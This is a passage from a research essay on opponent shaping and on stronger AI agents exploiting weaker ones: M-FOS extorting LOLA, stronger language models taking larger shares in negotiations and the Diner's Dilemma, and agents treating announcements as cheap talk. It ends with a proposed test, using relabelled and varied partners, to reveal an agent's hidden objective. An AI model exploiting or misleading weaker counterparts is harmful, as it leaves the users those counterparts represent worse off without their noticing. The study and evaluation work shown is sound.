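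An agent can also lose its status as a peer when a more advanced learner appears. M-FOS exploited LOLA, which had cooperated with other LOLA agents, and the Cooperative AI Foundation expects that a higher-order version of M-FOS could exploit M-FOS. The Foundation warns that if the only defence is a more powerful learning algorithm, the rising cost of computation could deepen existing inequalities in access to AI.

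Weaker learners sometimes gain from meeting a shaper. LOLA raised a naive learner's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and Shaper did the same in one grid game, but the ShapeLLM shaper left its partner far worse off. All three shapers were trained to increase their own return, which leads a shaper to raise its partner's return when that is the best way to raise its own, and to lower it when it isn't. A partner's gain in one game is therefore weak evidence that it will gain in another.

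Milinski makes a related point, which the Cooperative AI Foundation also cites, that extortion can count as "a fundamentally prosocial strategy" because it induces cooperation. This is largely true of total payoffs. When the shaper in the small model keeps p at 0.75, the two players together gain 1.75 over mutual defection, out of a possible 2. Judged by the total alone, this outcome is almost as good as mutual cooperation, but the learner gains only 0.5, or 29 per cent of the total, when mutual cooperation would give it 1.

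The human evidence in the same article also counts against treating generosity as a fixed trait. In Milinski's work, a significant minority of people chose generous strategies when every player had the same incentives, but switched to extortion when they had something extra to gain, such as a job. M-FOS extorted weak partners without any extra incentive.

"Intent" may also be the wrong word for the direction of a gradient. LOLA's update contains no plan to exploit anyone and applies the same rule to peers and naive learners, so it is fair to object to calling LOLA malicious. The practical conclusion still holds because it depends only on what the objective contains. If the objective leaves out the partner's return, nothing in training corrects a policy that keeps the partner's share small.

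But the result depends on what training finds as well as on the objective. One version of M-FOS, trained to maximize its own return, split the gains equally with LOLA only because its training hadn't found the policy that exploits LOLA. Equal treatment of a weaker agent can therefore come from a limited search as well as from concern for its welfare.

### Language models of unequal strength

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 match stronger language models with weaker ones. Most don't involve opponent shaping, and the models are usually instructed to pursue their own or their user's interests. Still, the studies show that the way equals divide gains often doesn't carry over to unequal pairs.

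Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade the belongings of 69 employees in a marketplace, with no human involvement once trading began. In two of the four versions, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The median price was $12. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.

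Deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63, while sales from Opus to Haiku averaged $24.18. That difference may partly reflect which items sold. The estimates for the same item are more reliable, and they show a difference in the same direction.

People did not notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic also found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or, after allowing for higher asking prices, on the prices sellers obtained, so the strength of the model mattered more in this market than the instructions people gave it.

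Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The next table shows how the buyer and seller divided the gains from trade in some of the pairings.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
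| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 38.8% | 61.2% |

A model that negotiates with a copy of itself always averages 50 per cent of the gains across the two roles, whatever its bargaining style. GPT-5.2 took about 59 per cent against the weaker GPT-5-mini, averaged over both roles. Gemini-3-Pro took about 56 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 59 per cent against Qwen3-Max, although its negotiations with itself had ended close to an even split. Gemini opened by claiming between 82 and 92 per cent of the gains. A copy of Gemini bargained just as hard, so their demands offset each other, whereas the other models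 made softer counteroffers.

This resembles the deadlock between extortioners in that the outcome between equally strong sides doesn't show how much each would take from a partner that concedes more easily. This doesn't mean that the more capable model always wins. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model did better in both roles, but the three models from different companies were all flagships, and their bargaining styles predicted the division better than their capability did. Nearly every model also profited from its deals, so even a small share left it better off than no agreement.

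*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar advantage for larger models in another family, Qwen2.5. It matched six models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, as buyers and sellers, and the larger ones got better deals in both roles. Bargaining over the price was zero-sum in that setting, so the tests include no cooperation between equals to compare with this advantage.

The evidence from repeated games is more mixed. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play the Diner's Dilemma for ten rounds. Each player orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and the group splits the bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but each earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap one and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Before ordering, each player announces a choice but is free to change it.

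Five Llama-4-Maverick agents earned 2.99 each. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82, while the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, all five ordered the expensive meal, so each earned 2.00.

For GPT-5.2, behaviour among equals did predict behaviour towards Llama, since it defected in both cases, but its partners responded differently. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama acting as if announcements were commitments, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. The gap was present from the first round, before any model could have learned from another, so it isn't evidence of shaping. It was also much smaller in the other five games.

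A stronger model can also fail to cooperate with a weaker one without exploiting it. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with each other. Every pairing with an 8-billion-parameter model ended in mutual defection, because the small model defected and the larger one defected in response. Here too, cooperation among equals failed to predict the outcome, but the larger model was defending itself. Asking the models to reason step by step weakened both patterns.

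Unequal results don't require a deliberate plan to exploit a weaker partner. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models often worked out a negotiating partner's preferences early and accurately, but rarely used this knowledge to trade one concession for another. Giving a model information about its partner didn't reliably help it. A stronger negotiator may therefore take a larger share just because it opens higher or concedes more slowly.

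### A test that would separate the objectives

To learn about an agent's intent, an observer has to watch it with partners that respond in different ways. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. If an observer sees agents in only one group, many different reward functions can explain their behaviour, even if the observer knows each agent's λ. Seeing the agents in several groups can determine the reward function up to a constant, as long as changing the groups changes the agents' situation enough. In a two-player game, seeing three agents play in all three possible pairs may be enough.

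Their model assumes that an agent weights everyone's welfare equally. An observer can't assume this here, since an agent might value its peers' returns and ignore those of weaker partners. The test therefore has to include weaker partners. The small model gives the following predictions for four types of partner, with the shaper's payoff first.

| Partner | Own-return shaper | Average-return shaper |
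|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat player | -1.00, -1.00 | -1.00, -1.00 |
| Naive learner, over 100 games | -0.69, -1.81 | -1.02, -1.02 |
| Always cooperates | 0, -3.00 | -1.00, -1.00 |
| Always defects | -2.00, -2.00 | -3.00, 0 |

The two objectives produce different behavior against every opponent in the table except the tit-for-tat player. The last row shows why a test shouldn't require cooperation with everyone. An agent that values both players' returns equally lets a fixed defector exploit it, because each cooperative move lowers its own return by 1 and raises the defector's by 2. A designer who wants weak agents to be treated fairly probably doesn't want the agent to accept this exploitation.

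A test of a trained agent could proceed as follows:

1. Vary the partner's strength while keeping the game the same. The partners should range from a copy of the agent to learners with less memory or foresight, and should include some that can't retaliate at all.
2. Hide the partner's identity, then repeat the games with true labels and with false ones. If the agent treats a naive learner better when the label describes it as a peer, its fairness depends on whom it believes it faces. If the label makes no difference but the division still changes with the partner, the agent is reacting to how the partner plays.
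3. Measure how the players divide the gains over mutual defection, and how often the agent defects after both have cooperated. Total payoff isn't enough, since extortion can produce most of the possible total.
4. Change the size of the gift. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, an agent gains from unreciprocated cooperation only when λ is above c/b. At the usual ratio of 2, an agent with λ at 0.3 looks selfish. If the gift is worth five times its cost, the same agent cooperates.
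5. Let the agent practise against the weaker partners under its original objective, then measure again. An equal division that disappears with practice came from inexperience.

Research on people has also used partners who can't retaliate. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) used repeated dictator games, in which one person chooses between two ways of dividing money and the other can't respond within the round. This separates concern for the other person from strategic reasoning about that round. But participants could recognise each other from one round to the next, so a selfish player might be generous in order to benefit in later rounds. A test of intent would therefore also need to hide identities.

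It also helps to distinguish a language model that is less capable from one that is in a weaker position. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game in which players trade coloured chips to reach a goal. On some boards, one player can reach the goal alone, while the other needs its help. Both players are copies of the same model, so any unequal split of the points comes from their positions. Repeating such games with a weaker model in each position in turn would show how much of an unequal result is due to ability.

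Passing the test would not prove that an agent's objective includes its partner's welfare. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained cooperated even with a program that always cooperated, although their training gave no weight to the program's return. They had apparently carried over a habit from games with partners that reciprocate. The practice stage is meant to expose such habits, because an agent trained only on its own return would gradually lose them.

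Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Meulemans and colleagues hid identities and varied the partner's strength, but all of their agents maximised their own return, so there were no caring agents for comparison. The M-FOS study compared the two objectives but fixed the roles of shaper and learner in advance.
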